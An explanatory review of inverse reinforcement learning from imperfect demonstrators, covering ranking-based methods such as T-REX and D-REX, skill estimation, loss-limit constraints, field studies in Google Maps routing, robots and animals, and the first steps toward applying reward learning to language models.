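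Anchors are most convincing when they follow from the situation being studied. Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026), as described by Rawat and Rust, used adversarial IRL to study real readers of serial fiction. They assumed that a reader who leaves gets nothing more from the story. This let them separate the appeal of the current episode from the expected value of later ones, even though the reward depended on the reader's actions.

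The assumption of rational expectations is harder to defend when demonstrators hold false beliefs. Rawat and Rust warn that many recent methods make this assumption without stating it. These methods learn from records of what happened after each action, without estimating the dynamics, and so treat the actual outcomes as the ones the demonstrator expected.

When the reward is obvious, economists can drop the assumption of rational expectations and infer people's beliefs, much as Reddy and colleagues did. In a 2025 study of professional tennis, researchers assumed that servers want only to win the game. They inferred what servers believed about their chances from where the serves were aimed, and attributed suboptimal choices to distorted beliefs. If some servers were also saving energy for later games, researchers using this method would mistake that aim for a false belief.

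Economists have also begun to model limited attention. Rawat and Rust describe a 2020 method that treats paying attention as carrying a penalty. It tests whether someone's choices are consistent with weighing this penalty against the benefit of knowing more, and it estimates the penalty and the reward together. They consider such work rare, and write that researchers still know little about how to tell whether people choose badly because they cannot work out the best option or because they hold false beliefs.

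## Can an inferred reward lead to better behaviour than the demonstrators'?

A machine that knew what the hiker wanted could reach summits that the hiker never reaches. One approach is to model the planning biases that cause people to err. Other methods don't model the causes and instead use information about how good each demonstration is, which may be a ranking, an estimate of each demonstrator's skill, or a stated limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses.

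### Why common mistakes look valuable

Suppose a learner watches ten hikers at the far fork, where the summit is the better choice. One, a guide, goes to the summit, and the other nine go to the viewpoint. If the learner pools their choices and assumes noisy rationality with β at 1, it infers that the viewpoint is better by log 9, or about 2.2, because more hikers chose it.

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, prove more generally that if every demonstrator contributes the same number of demonstrations, the policy from maximum entropy IRL earns exactly the demonstrators' average reward, because it matches their average features. A machine that plans perfectly for the inferred reward can do better when mistakes are scattered and rare, like the office worker's two coffees, but not when most of the demonstrators make the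 same mistake.

Telling the learner who is less reliable may not be enough. Suppose the learner assigns the guide a β of 1 and every other hiker a β of 0.2. Each other hiker's choice is weak evidence, but six of them together outweigh the guide's, because 6 × 0.2 is more than 1. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* proves that this can happen for any fixed values of β above zero if there are enough bad demonstrators.

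### Learning from a ranking

A hiker tries three times to climb a 1,000-metre mountain and turns back at 300, 500 and 700 metres. A machine that matches the hiker's average behaviour will turn back at about 500 metres. But if the hiker ranks the higher attempts as better, a reward that increases with altitude explains the ranking, and a machine that maximises that reward will keep going to the top.

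Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, built a method called T-REX on this idea. A neural network assigns a reward to each state, and R(i) is the total over demonstration i. Training minimises

L = −Σ log [exp(R(j)) / (exp(R(i)) + exp(R(j)))],

where the sum runs over all pairs in which j ranks above i. The fraction is the noisy-rationality formula for a choice between two demonstrations, so the loss falls as higher-ranked demonstrations get higher totals. To get more training examples, the program compares short excerpts instead of whole demonstrations. Ordinary reinforcement learning then finds a policy for the learned reward.

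The researchers tested T-REX on eight Atari video games. For each game, they took 12 demonstrations from programs that had not finished learning, ranked them by their true scores, and hid the score display from the network. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled its score in four of them.

The failures show that a reward can fit a ranking and still be wrong. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games that neither side won decisively. Likewise, if the higher attempts in the mountain example also took longer, a reward for time spent walking would fit the ranking too, and a machine with that reward might walk in circles. In Hero, a maze game with several objectives, T-REX scored 0, although the best demonstration had scored 13,235. In Q*bert, the policy found a repeatable trick for luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which none of the demonstrations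 contained, and scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration. But the learned reward predicted true scores poorly, so the high score is little evidence that the reward was right.

With demonstrations from human novices, T-REX beat the best player in three of five games. It scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge and less than half the best human score in Ms Pacman. In another test, paid online workers ranked the programs' demonstrations by watching pairs of videos. Their majority judgements agreed with the true scores 59% to 88% of the time, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games, but it scored almost nothing in Enduro, where the workers were least accurate.

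A learner can also rank a demonstrator's attempts by the order in which they were made, assuming that later ones are better. This worked about as well as true rankings in most of the tests with simulated robots. It would mislead the learner if the demonstrator tired or picked up a bad habit.

Even a correct ranking can mislead if it leaves out important comparisons. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* gives an example that amounts to this. An expert takes the best of three routes, two other people nearly always take the middling one, and a fourth person takes the worst. The ranking places each of the first three people above the fourth but does not compare them with one another. If the rewards of the three routes must be at least zero and add up to 1, minimising the loss gives all the reward to the middling route, because two of the three comparisons favour that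 route. If the ranking also places the expert above each of the two people on the middling route, all the reward moves to the best route.

### Making a ranking by adding noise

When nobody is available to rank demonstrations, a program can create a ranking itself by generating worse ones. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduced a method for this, D-REX, which works as follows.

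1. Train a policy to copy the demonstrator.
2. Run the copy many times, replacing a chosen share of its actions with random ones.
3. Rank the runs by how little noise they contain.
4. Apply T-REX to this ranking.

The method assumes that its copy of the demonstrators' behaviour is better than random behaviour and that more noise makes the copy worse. It therefore treats anything that becomes rarer as noise increases, such as staying upright, as valuable.

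The same paper gives a condition under which a machine is sure to beat the demonstrations' average. It assumes that the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose sizes add up to at most 1. The condition is

J* − J(D) > e₁ + 2e₂ / (1 − γ).

J* is the true reward of the best policy, and J(D) is the average true reward of the demonstrations. The error e₁ is the largest difference in any feature's expected total between the machine's policy and the best one, and e₂ is the largest error in the learned reward of any state. If γ is 0.99 and e₂ is 0.01, the last term is 2, so the demonstrators must fall short of the best policy by more than 2, which is a modest requirement if the best possible total is 100.

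Poor demonstrators leave more room for improvement, but their demonstrations may also produce larger errors in the inferred reward. The condition explains how a machine can outperform its demonstrators, but users can't use it to predict whether one will, because computing any of these quantities requires knowing the true reward.

Brown and colleagues also prove that each random, correct comparison rules out about half of the remaining wrong rewards, so seven leave less than 1% of them. D-REX's comparisons are not random, however, and they are correct only if noise lowers the true reward.

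The table compares each method's scores with those of the best demonstration it received. The two methods received different demonstrations.

| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
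| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

D-REX also beat the best demonstration in two simulated robot tasks, bringing its total to eight tasks out of nine. Its Q*bert score came from a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. Since many games reward survival, the researchers also trained a program whose only reward was 1 for each step it stayed alive. D-REX did better than this program in every game except Pong.

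These scores are somewhat inflated. For both methods, the researchers trained three policies on the learned reward and reported the one with the highest true score, a choice that someone with only the learned reward could not make.

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, object that D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels, not their size. They prove that, for three runs with increasing noise, its loss is lowest when the middle run's total reward is exactly halfway between the other two, whether the middle run has 1% noise or 50%. When they added noise to well-trained policies in ten tasks, performance followed an S-shaped curve whose position and steepness varied by task.

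Their own method first uses adversarial IRL to get a rough reward and a policy. It then adds noise to the policy, scores the noisy runs with the rough reward, fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, and trains a new reward to match the curve. In three simulated robot tasks, the new reward's correlation with the true one was 0.94 to 0.97, compared with 0.62 to 0.85 for D-REX. The resulting policies outperformed the demonstrations by 141% to 192%, compared with 39% to 89% for D-REX. A real robot that learned a table-tennis stroke from a person returned the ball 32% faster than the person's demonstrations, with 40% more topspin.

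The first step is a weak point because adversarial IRL gets its rough reward by treating the demonstrations as good. If the demonstrator has a consistent flaw, the rough reward may already assign high values to the flawed behaviour.

Noise is also a crude substitute for human error. *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021) points out that a random action may be harmless in most states and disastrous in a few. Random actions also cover only some of the ways of doing a task badly. In more complex tasks, performance may not fall steadily as noise increases, according to *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026). The same paper notes that a policy trained on a fixed learned reward may reach states unlike any in the demonstrations, where the reward is unreliable.

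### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

Beliaev and Pedarsani's method, IRLEED, needs no ranking, but it requires a record of which demonstrations came from the same person. It assumes that demonstrator i acts on a distorted reward, r + εᵢ, where r is the shared true reward and εᵢ is a personal error. The behavioural model is roughly noisy rationality, with action values computed under r + εᵢ and a separate βᵢ for each demonstrator. The method therefore distinguishes someone who chooses erratically from someone who consistently pursues a slightly wrong goal.

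The program adjusts all these quantities together. It changes each εᵢ until the model's average features match that demonstrator's. It changes r to reduce the differences in average features across all the demonstrators, giving more weight to those with a higher βᵢ. If the model scores higher than a demonstrator under that demonstrator's distorted reward, the program lowers their βᵢ.

The likelihood alone allows the program to set r to zero and attribute everything to the personal errors, which would mean that the demonstrators share no goal. The practical version prevents this by penalising large errors. The true reward is then one possible answer among others, and Beliaev and Pedarsani do not guarantee that the program will find it.

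In the first test, on a simulated grid, IRLEED's policies improved on those of maximum entropy IRL by an average of 30.3% over 121 combinations of bias and randomness. The improvement was largest when demonstrators were biased but not very erratic. The next tests used three simulated demonstrators at a time in two control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. The table gives average returns relative to the best of the three demonstrators, whose return is set to 1. The standard method here is inverse soft-Q learning, which learns a single function that represents both the reward and the policy.

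| Task and demonstrators | Average demonstrator | Standard method | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing, biased and erratic | 0.58 | 0.97 | 1.55 |
| Pole balancing, biased only | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| Spacecraft landing, biased and erratic | 0.46 | 0.68 | 1.28 |
| Spacecraft landing, biased only | 0.57 | 0.94 | 1.30 |

IRLEED beat the best demonstrator in all four cases, without any information about which demonstrator was best. But the researchers had generated each demonstrator's bias separately. In the grid test, the biases were random numbers that averaged zero, so they tended to cancel out across demonstrators. People who grew up in the same culture or trained at the same school are likely to share biases.

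The test with human data provides little evidence about human error. It combined an expert program's games with recordings of skilled human players. The recordings had different colours and frame rates from the program's games, so the main difficulty was probably the format of the data rather than mistakes in the play. Adding the human games raised IRLEED's score from 768 to 910 in Space Invaders and from 8,049 to 9,336 in Q*bert, while the standard method hardly improved. In a further test with a simulated hopping robot, combining data from one expert and two weaker demonstrators gave worse results than using the expert's data alone.

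### Limits on how much each demonstrator loses

Constraint methods rule out rewards instead of searching for the most probable one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) starts with an optimal demonstrator, whose behaviour usually fits a large set of rewards, and adds weaker demonstrators to shrink that set. The learner must know an upper limit on how much worse each weaker demonstrator performs than the optimal one.

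Suppose the best racing driver always brakes late at a certain corner. This shows that late braking is at least as good as early braking, but not how much better it is. A test driver brakes early there, and the team knows that this loses at most 0.2. The learner can then discard every reward under which early braking is worse by more than 0.2. If the corner later becomes too wet for late braking, the learner can still treat early braking as a good option.

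Weaker demonstrators are therefore most informative when they act differently from the optimal one but perform nearly as well. A test driver adds nothing if they brake exactly like the champion, or if the limit on how much worse they perform is so loose that every reward satisfies it. The method can infer a reward that transfers better to other tasks, but a machine can't outperform an optimal demonstrator on the original task.

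*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* uses such limits without needing an optimal demonstrator. Let dₖ list how often demonstrator k takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less and the total scaled to 1. The demonstrator's return under a candidate reward r is then the sum r·dₖ. The learner keeps r only if, for every demonstrator,

(best possible return under r) − r·dₖ ≤ εₖ,

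where εₖ is that demonstrator's declared limit. The best possible return is awkward to compute for every candidate, so the program searches for a value for each state at the same time as the reward. It requires each state's value to be at least the reward of any action there plus the discounted value of what follows. The value of the starting state, suitably scaled, is then never less than the best possible return, and it can replace that return in the condition. All the conditions are linear, so a linear program can handle them.

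Two theorems limit how wrong the remaining rewards can be. Both measure the error as the most a truly optimal policy would appear to lose under any remaining reward. This loss can't exceed 1 on the paper's scale.

The first theorem covers demonstrators who are close to optimal, individually or as a group. For any weighted average of their visit frequencies, the error is at most the total difference between that average and the optimal policy's frequencies, plus the average of the declared limits under the same weights. If 5% of the visits are in the wrong places, the total difference is 0.1, because that 5% is missing from some places and extra in others. With declared limits of 0.1, the error is then at most 0.2.

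The second theorem applies even if every demonstrator is poor, provided that together they rule out every seriously wrong reward. A finite number of demonstrators can be enough for this. Suppose a demonstrator's loss limit is 0.30 and their loss under the correct reward is 0.27. Under a wrong reward, the truly optimal policy appears to lose 0.10 and still beats the demonstrator by at least 0.27. The demonstrator then appears to lose at least 0.37, which is over the limit, so the learner discards the wrong reward. The error is at most δ if each demonstrator's loss under the correct reward is within δ of their limit and, for every reward under which the optimal policy loses more than δ, that policy beats some demonstrator by at least as much as it does under the correct reward.

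The limits must therefore be at or just above the demonstrators' real losses. When nobody knows the right limits, the paper suggests starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance.

The main experiment used a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals, each carrying the traveller from one cell to another. Each demonstrator knew how to use one portal and ignored the rest. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the average error of the inferred reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum entropy IRL, the error barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because nearly all the demonstrators made the same mistake at every portal. In another version, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. The error then fell from 0.428 to 0.002, and with maximum entropy IRL it fell from 0.594 to 0.330.

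These errors measure how much the optimal policy appears to lose under the inferred reward, not how well a machine would do by pursuing that reward. A reward that is the same everywhere would have zero error, but a machine would learn nothing from it. To avoid such rewards, the method picks the remaining reward under which the demonstrators beat a poor baseline policy by the widest margin.

The second experiment trained a small language model to judge solutions to arithmetic problems. Each solution was a chain of one to five calls to tools such as "add" or "multiply". Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The win rate was how often the model scored a correct solution above one with a single wrong tool name. It averaged 0.702 for the constraint method, rising from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with five. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 0.323,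 which is worse than guessing.

The comparison favoured the constraint method because its baseline solutions had "unknown" in every place. This gave it direct evidence that "unknown" was a bad answer, evidence that maximum entropy IRL did not have. The test also only required choosing between two written solutions, so it does not show whether a model trained on this reward would write better ones.

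### A mistake that everyone makes

All these methods can fail when the demonstrators share a bias. Suppose a trail crosses ten patches of bog before it reaches the far fork. At each patch, a hiker can step on stones or into the bog, and stepping into the bog has a reward of −1. At the fork, going to the viewpoint is worth 1.8 and going to the summit is worth 6.56. Every hiker looks only two steps ahead, so they all use the stones and then go to the viewpoint.

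D-REX copies this behaviour and adds noise. Suppose it compares walks in which 20% of the choices are random with walks in which all of them are. The copy then departs from the hikers' choice 10% of the time in the first kind and 50% in the second. The average true reward falls from about 1.28 to −0.82, so more noise makes the walks worse, as D-REX assumes. But the noisier walks also reach the summit more often. The reward that best fits the ranking gives each step into the bog −2.2 and makes the summit worth 2.2 less than the viewpoint. A machine with this reward avoids the bog and never goes to the summit.

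IRLEED has a similar problem. Suppose three hikers act as if the summit were worth 2, 3 and 4 less than the viewpoint. Their behaviour fits the true reward, in which the summit is worth 4.76 more, if each hiker has a large error. It also fits a shared reward in which the summit is worth 3 less, with errors of 1, 0 and −1. IRLEED penalises large errors, which favours the second explanation.

Correct limits do not solve the problem either. Under a reward that makes the viewpoint the best destination, the hikers lose nothing, so no upper limit on their losses can exclude that reward. The rule for picking a reward then tends to favour it, because the hikers beat a random walker by a wide margin under it. The same effect appears in the portal experiment. When there was only one demonstrator, that person did not know 19 of the 20 portals, and the errors shrank as people who knew those portals joined.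 According to the paper on that experiment, its method can inherit systematic errors from demonstrators.

A ranking could reveal the mistake if one hiker took the wrong turning, ended up on the summit and called it the best walk. The main advantage of asking people to rank is that they can often recognise a better result than they can produce. Ranking doesn't help if the people ranking share the demonstrators' false belief. The office worker who wrongly thinks her colleague prefers tea would rank the days she brought him tea above the days she brought coffee.

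## How well have inferred rewards held up with real people and animals?

Field studies judge an inferred reward by how well it predicts behaviour or by how well a machine performs with it, because nobody knows the true reward of a real driver or animal. In most of the examples and simulations so far, the true reward was known, so the learner's answer could be checked against it.

### Choosing routes for drivers

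*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes what was then the largest published use of IRL in the real world. The demonstrators were people using the app to navigate by car or, in some regions, by moped or scooter. The researchers trained on 110 million of their trips and tested on another 10 million, all from a two-week period. The average car trip was 9.7 km long and crossed about 100 road segments.

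The inferred reward assigns a penalty to each road segment, based on features such as predicted travel time, distance, surface and road type. The best version added a separate correction for every segment, for a total of 360 million adjustable numbers. The road network was too large to process at once, so the researchers divided it into regions and inferred a reward for each. When someone asks for a route, the app can look up the stored rewards and run a fast route search. A copied policy would instead have to specify a turn at every junction for every possible destination.

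The researchers' algorithm, RHIP, combines two older methods. Maximum entropy IRL evaluates every route to the destination, which is slow, while maximum margin planning evaluates only the best one, which is fast but works poorly when behaviour is noisy.

1. Use an ordinary route search to find the best total reward from each segment to the destination.
2. Starting from these values, compute the probability of each turn as maximum entropy IRL would, but looking only H steps ahead.
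3. Simulate drivers who choose by these probabilities for H steps and then follow the best route.
4. Raise the reward of segments that real drivers use more than simulated ones, lower it in the opposite case, and repeat.

With H at 10, RHIP trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL and exactly matched slightly more car trips in nine test cities (50.3% versus 50.1%). The researchers suggest that people may weigh all the nearby options but only approximate what lies beyond them, though such a small difference is thin evidence for this. The richer reward function mattered much more, since RHIP matched 45.5% of trips with a simple weighted sum of features.

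The table gives the share of test trips in which the recommended route was exactly the one the driver took.

| How the route was chosen | Car trips worldwide | Moped and scooter trips in test cities |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 38.9% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.8% | 44.8% |
| Inferred reward | 49.6% | 55.6% |

This is a substantial improvement, and the same reward worked for trips to many different destinations. But it doesn't show that the learner recovered the drivers' goals. Suppose 90 drivers in 100 take the main road because they have never heard of a back road that would save them three minutes. A reward that correctly values their time favors the back road and matches only 10 trips, so it scores worse than a reward with an unjustified penalty on the back road, which matches 90.

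All the drivers had navigation switched on, so many were presumably following a route the app had suggested. A match may therefore partly reflect Google Maps' earlier recommendations.

Some of the inferred rewards clearly aren't preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that was never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the program gave that segment a large bonus. The bonus produced the right route by compensating for the map's error. If someone corrects the map and leaves the bonus in place, the app will overrate the road.

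When the researchers used one region's reward in another, it matched fewer routes. They attribute this to local preferences, which is plausible, but a feature such as "unpaved road" may also mean good gravel in one region and deep mud in another. The researchers acknowledge that some of the learned rewards will not reflect what users really want, despite considerable effort to remove poor routes from the data. That filtering also requires judgement. For example, they removed trips that contained loops, although some people may drive in a loop for pleasure.

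### Robots in unfamiliar places

The autonomous helicopter of Abbeel, Coates and Ng was an early success in robotics. Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018) describe in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* how engineers recorded an expert flying a radio-controlled helicopter, estimated the rewards behind the expert's commands, and used those rewards to train a program that flew the helicopter itself.

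In *CREStE*, Zhang, Sikchi and colleagues (2025) tested whether an inferred reward still works in new places. They wanted a small wheeled robot to cross parks, shopping centres and residential streets without a detailed map, and collected three hours of expert demonstrations. The learner used camera and laser measurements to build a bird's-eye view of the robot's surroundings and inferred a reward for each spot in it.

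The researchers also collected examples of bad routes. Where the robot's planned path differed from the expert's, a program drew several alternative paths, and a person marked the unacceptable ones. Training then looked for the reward that maximises

J(expert) − [αJ(bad routes) + (1 − α)J(robot)],

where J is the expected total reward and α sets how much the bad routes count. When α is 0, the robot learns from demonstrations alone, much as in Abbeel and Ng's method. When α is 1, it learns only from the comparison between good and bad routes.

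In the tests, an operator took over whenever the robot broke ordinary rules of navigation, for example by leaving the pavement. The table shows the average number of interventions per 100 metres over two places that appeared in the training data and three that did not.

| Method | Familiar places | New places |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance only | 10.4 | 11.0 |
| Reward from demonstrations alone | 7.7 | 7.2 |
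| Reward from demonstrations and bad routes | 2.3 | 1.5 |

Both inferred rewards worked about as well in new places as in familiar ones. With the reward inferred from demonstrations alone, the robot needed many interventions even where the experts had driven, so poor transfer was not that reward's main weakness. Demonstrations of good driving had apparently left too much uncertainty about which features of a scene mattered. These figures come from runs of about 100 metres, with only two runs per place, but a longer test gave a similar result. On an unfamiliar 1.9 km route, the robot with the full method needed one intervention, while the best competing system needed 48 and did not finish.

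Counting operator interventions is a better measure than matching routes, because the operator judges what the robot does, not whether it copied someone. But an operator who overlooks the same mistakes as the demonstrators will not intervene when the robot repeats them. The robot also had a separate, hand-written program for avoiding collisions, so the tests provide little evidence of whether the inferred reward penalises collisions enough.

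Engineers who use inferred rewards to drive cars on public roads limit what those rewards decide. Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, inferred a reward from more than 500 hours of expert driving and tested it in heavy traffic on the Las Vegas Strip. A separate safety filter discarded dangerous paths before the reward chose among the rest. Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TreeIRL*, report that the safety driver had to take over from this system several times. In TreeIRL, a search program first finds paths that are safe and make progress. A reward inferred from 1,360 hours of expert driving then picks the most human-like of them, which mainly affects comfort. The team drove TreeIRL more than 500 miles around Las Vegas.

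Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, limit the inferred reward differently, using it as a bonus for progress on top of a signal for completing the task. Their robot arm learned tasks such as opening a hinged box, with five demonstrations of each. A language model wrote formulas that estimate progress from the movements of tracked objects, and another program tuned the numbers in them.

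The researchers then kept the formula for box-opening but moved the box, turned the camera by about 45 degrees, or substituted a box of a different size and colour. After 30 minutes of practice in each new situation, the arm opened the box in 15 to 20 of 20 attempts. It never succeeded when it practised with the completion signal alone.

The bonus is a form of potential shaping, which cannot change the best policy. The completion signal therefore defines the goal, and the demonstrations only help the arm find it faster. These results show that hints about how to do a task can transfer well, but the arm did not have to infer what people wanted. The fitting procedure also favours formulas in which progress rises throughout each demonstration, so it would tend to count a clumsy demonstrator's fumbling as progress.

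### Worms, rats and mice

Researchers rely on behaviour even more with animals than with people, because they can't ask an animal what it wants. Yamaguchi and colleagues studied the roundworm *C. elegans*, which remembers the temperature at which it grew up. They kept worms at 20°C with plenty of food, then put 80 to 150 of them at a time on a plate that was warmer at one end. Over an hour, they tracked the temperature each worm experienced and how fast it was changing.

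Their behavioural model allows for the fact that a moving worm tends to keep going in the same direction. The probability of moving from state s to state s′ is proportional to

p(s′ | s) × exp(v(s′)),

where p is the probability of reaching s′ by simply carrying on, and v is the value of being there. If a worm would drift into either of two states equally often, but one is worth 1 more, the model predicts that the worm enters that state 2.7 times as often as the other. The researchers estimated v from the tracks and calculated the reward from it.

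The inferred values were highest at a steady 20°C. The worms favoured rising temperatures in colder places and falling temperatures in warmer ones. Worms that had grown up at 20°C without food avoided that temperature and responded only to the temperature itself, not to whether it was rising or falling. Worms without a particular pair of heat-sensing neurons moved towards the cold.

A model that included the change in temperature predicted held-out movements better than one that left it out, and simulated worms gathered near 20°C, as the real ones had. These results show that the model describes the worms' movements well. But the researchers fitted new values to each group of worms instead of using one group's values to predict what another would do.

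It is also unclear whether the worms seek 20°C for its own sake. The test plate had no food, but the fed worms presumably went to 20°C because they had learned to associate it with food, and the starved worms avoided it because they had learned to associate it with a lack of food. The goal of finding food could then explain the behavior of both groups, even though IRL infers opposite temperature preferences for them. If the food were at 17°C, a machine that pursued the fed worms' inferred reward would still take them to 20°C.

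*Spatial preferences account for inter-animal variability during the continual learning* tested predictions in new conditions, but using a model of how rats learn instead of IRL. The researchers fitted the model to the rats' behaviour under two task rules. It then predicted much of their behaviour under other rules, with some failures.

The rats learned a second rule faster than a similar earlier one, but this doesn't necessarily mean that they had grasped the general structure of the task. The model achieved similar rates of reward without any such understanding.

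### Human and artificial demonstrators

Many comparisons of IRL methods, including Shah and colleagues' tests of learned planners, used only simulated demonstrators. A few tests used human data, including the ten-person Lunar Lander test and IRLEED's test on recorded games. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) examined whether the kind of demonstrator affects which methods work best.

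They trained more than 500,000 agents using adversarial IRL and related classifier-based methods, varying over 50 design choices. Two of their tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated five-fingered hand, had demonstrations from both people and trained programs. In the table, D is the classifier's estimated probability that a step came from the demonstrator.

| Design choice | Best for programs' demonstrations | Best for people's demonstrations |
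|---|---|---|
| Reward calculated from D | ln D − ln(1 − D) | −ln(1 − D) |
| What the classifier sees | States and actions | States only |
| Classifier | Regularisation helps less | Smaller network, with more regularisation |

Orsini and colleagues suggest several reasons for the differences. People sometimes paused to think, so in some situations the most common recorded action was to do nothing. They could also end an attempt whenever they liked, while the learner always had to act for exactly 200 steps. Some human attempts were longer, so the learner could not match them exactly. In theory, the reward that worked best with programs' demonstrations imposes an unlimited penalty for visiting a state that the demonstrator never visits. The one that worked best with people's demonstrations imposes a limited penalty, which may help when an exact match is impossible.

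Two tasks are too few for a general conclusion about people, as Orsini and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the differences may come from how the researchers collected the data, such as letting people decide when to stop. The study also measured how well policies performed, not whether the rewards would transfer. Even so, the study shows that a method's success with artificial demonstrators is weak evidence that it will work best with human ones.

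Two other studies of human demonstrations looked at copying instead of reward inference. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021) compared six methods on human demonstrations of varying quality and released the data, partly because few human datasets were public. *SynthDemo-RL* (2026) trained robot policies on either human demonstrations or the same number of successful artificial ones. On average, the policies succeeded 97.7% of the time with human data and 56.7% with artificial data.

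The researchers suspected that the artificial movements were too fast and abrupt. In one set of tasks, they limited the movements to speeds measured in people, but this narrowed a 42.5-point gap by only 4.9 points. Artificial demonstrations evidently differ from human ones in ways that are hard to identify and correct.

### Judging a reward when nobody knows the true one

Studies most often judge an inferred reward by how well it predicts behaviour, but this measure cannot distinguish a goal from a mistake that many people share. In Shah and colleagues' simulations, the learner that predicted behaviour best had inferred a nearly worthless reward.

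Simulations by Xu and colleagues show a similar problem. When they replaced their progress formula with a neural network, the correlation between estimated progress and elapsed time in successful attempts rose from 0.97 to 0.99. But the network was worse at ranking successful, partly successful and random attempts, and its agreement with the simulator's own reward fell from 0.80 to 0.60. The network was trained only on successes and did not recognise new kinds of failure.

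Another measure is whether a machine completes the task. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues, 2026) reports this for robot arms that learned from recordings of human-operated demonstrations. After less than 40 minutes of learning, one arm picked up an object and put it in place 82% of the time, compared with 12% for an arm that copied the demonstrations.

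These figures come from the best version saved during training, which the researchers had to pick by knowing which attempts had succeeded. The final version succeeded 68% of the time. In a block-pushing task, the best version always succeeded, while the final one succeeded only 62% of the time. Someone with no independent test of success would not know which version to use. Completing the task is also only part of what people want, since a robot can open a box but damage the hinge.

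Researchers can first test a method on simulated demonstrators whose reward they know. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) does this before turning to real mice. Such a test can reveal faults in the method, but it can't show that real mice behave as the simulation assumes.

Ghosal and colleagues gave people a goal so that the intended reward was known, but people may not pursue exactly the goal they are given. In Orsini and colleagues' door-opening task, the official score was highest when the door was fully open, but people sometimes stopped a little earlier. An accurate inference of their goal would then look slightly wrong when judged against the official score.

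Brain signals offer a check that doesn't depend on behaviour. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) inferred rewards from the movements of freely exploring mice and reports that the results correlated with recorded dopamine levels. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because dopamine activity is thought to signal the difference between expected and actual reward, not the reward itself, as Yamaguchi and colleagues note. The 2025 study also used a reward distribution whose shape was chosen to resemble known dopamine signals, so a similar shape in the results is not independent confirmation.

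An experimenter can also change the situation so that competing explanations predict different behaviour. For the drivers who avoid the back road, the simplest change is to tell them about it. If they switch and keep using it, they probably hadn't known about it, and the inferred penalty was wrong. If they try it once and return to the main road, they may have a reason that the map doesn't record, such as a blind corner, or they may have gone back out of habit. Their choices alone would not show which explanation is right.

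## Do rewards learned from written demonstrations work for language models?

Drivers and robot operators demonstrate their goals by moving, but people also demonstrate goals in writing when they answer a question, solve a problem or summarise an article. Developers of language models collect such writing because they want a model to pursue the writers' aims, such as being correct and clear. But the writers, like other demonstrators, make mistakes.

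### Writing as a series of decisions

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Writing can be treated as a decision problem in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model's probabilities for that token. The dynamics are trivial because each chosen token is added to the text. Unlike the hallway, where someone could swap the rooms, these dynamics can't change within a single answer, so the main danger in transfer comes from prompts that raise considerations the demonstrations never involved. In a conversation, the user's replies are also part of the dynamics, and they vary from one user to another.

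Language models usually learn from written answers through *supervised fine-tuning*, a form of copying. Training raises the probability of each token the person wrote, given the person's text up to that point. But when the model writes an answer, it has to continue its own text, which may contain mistakes unlike anything in the training data. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) and *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) both cite theoretical results in which the resulting loss grows with the square of the answer's length. For example, if a model has a 0.1% chance of going wrong at each token and writes nonsense from then on, it will write on average about 5 bad tokens in a 100-token answer and about 19 in a 200-token answer.

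A reward function lets a model train on its own text, which might reduce this problem. But language models ordinarily can't delete a token, so they can't fully undo a mistake. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) give this as a reason why this training barely improved accuracy in one of their tests on school mathematics, although it did make the answers more varied.

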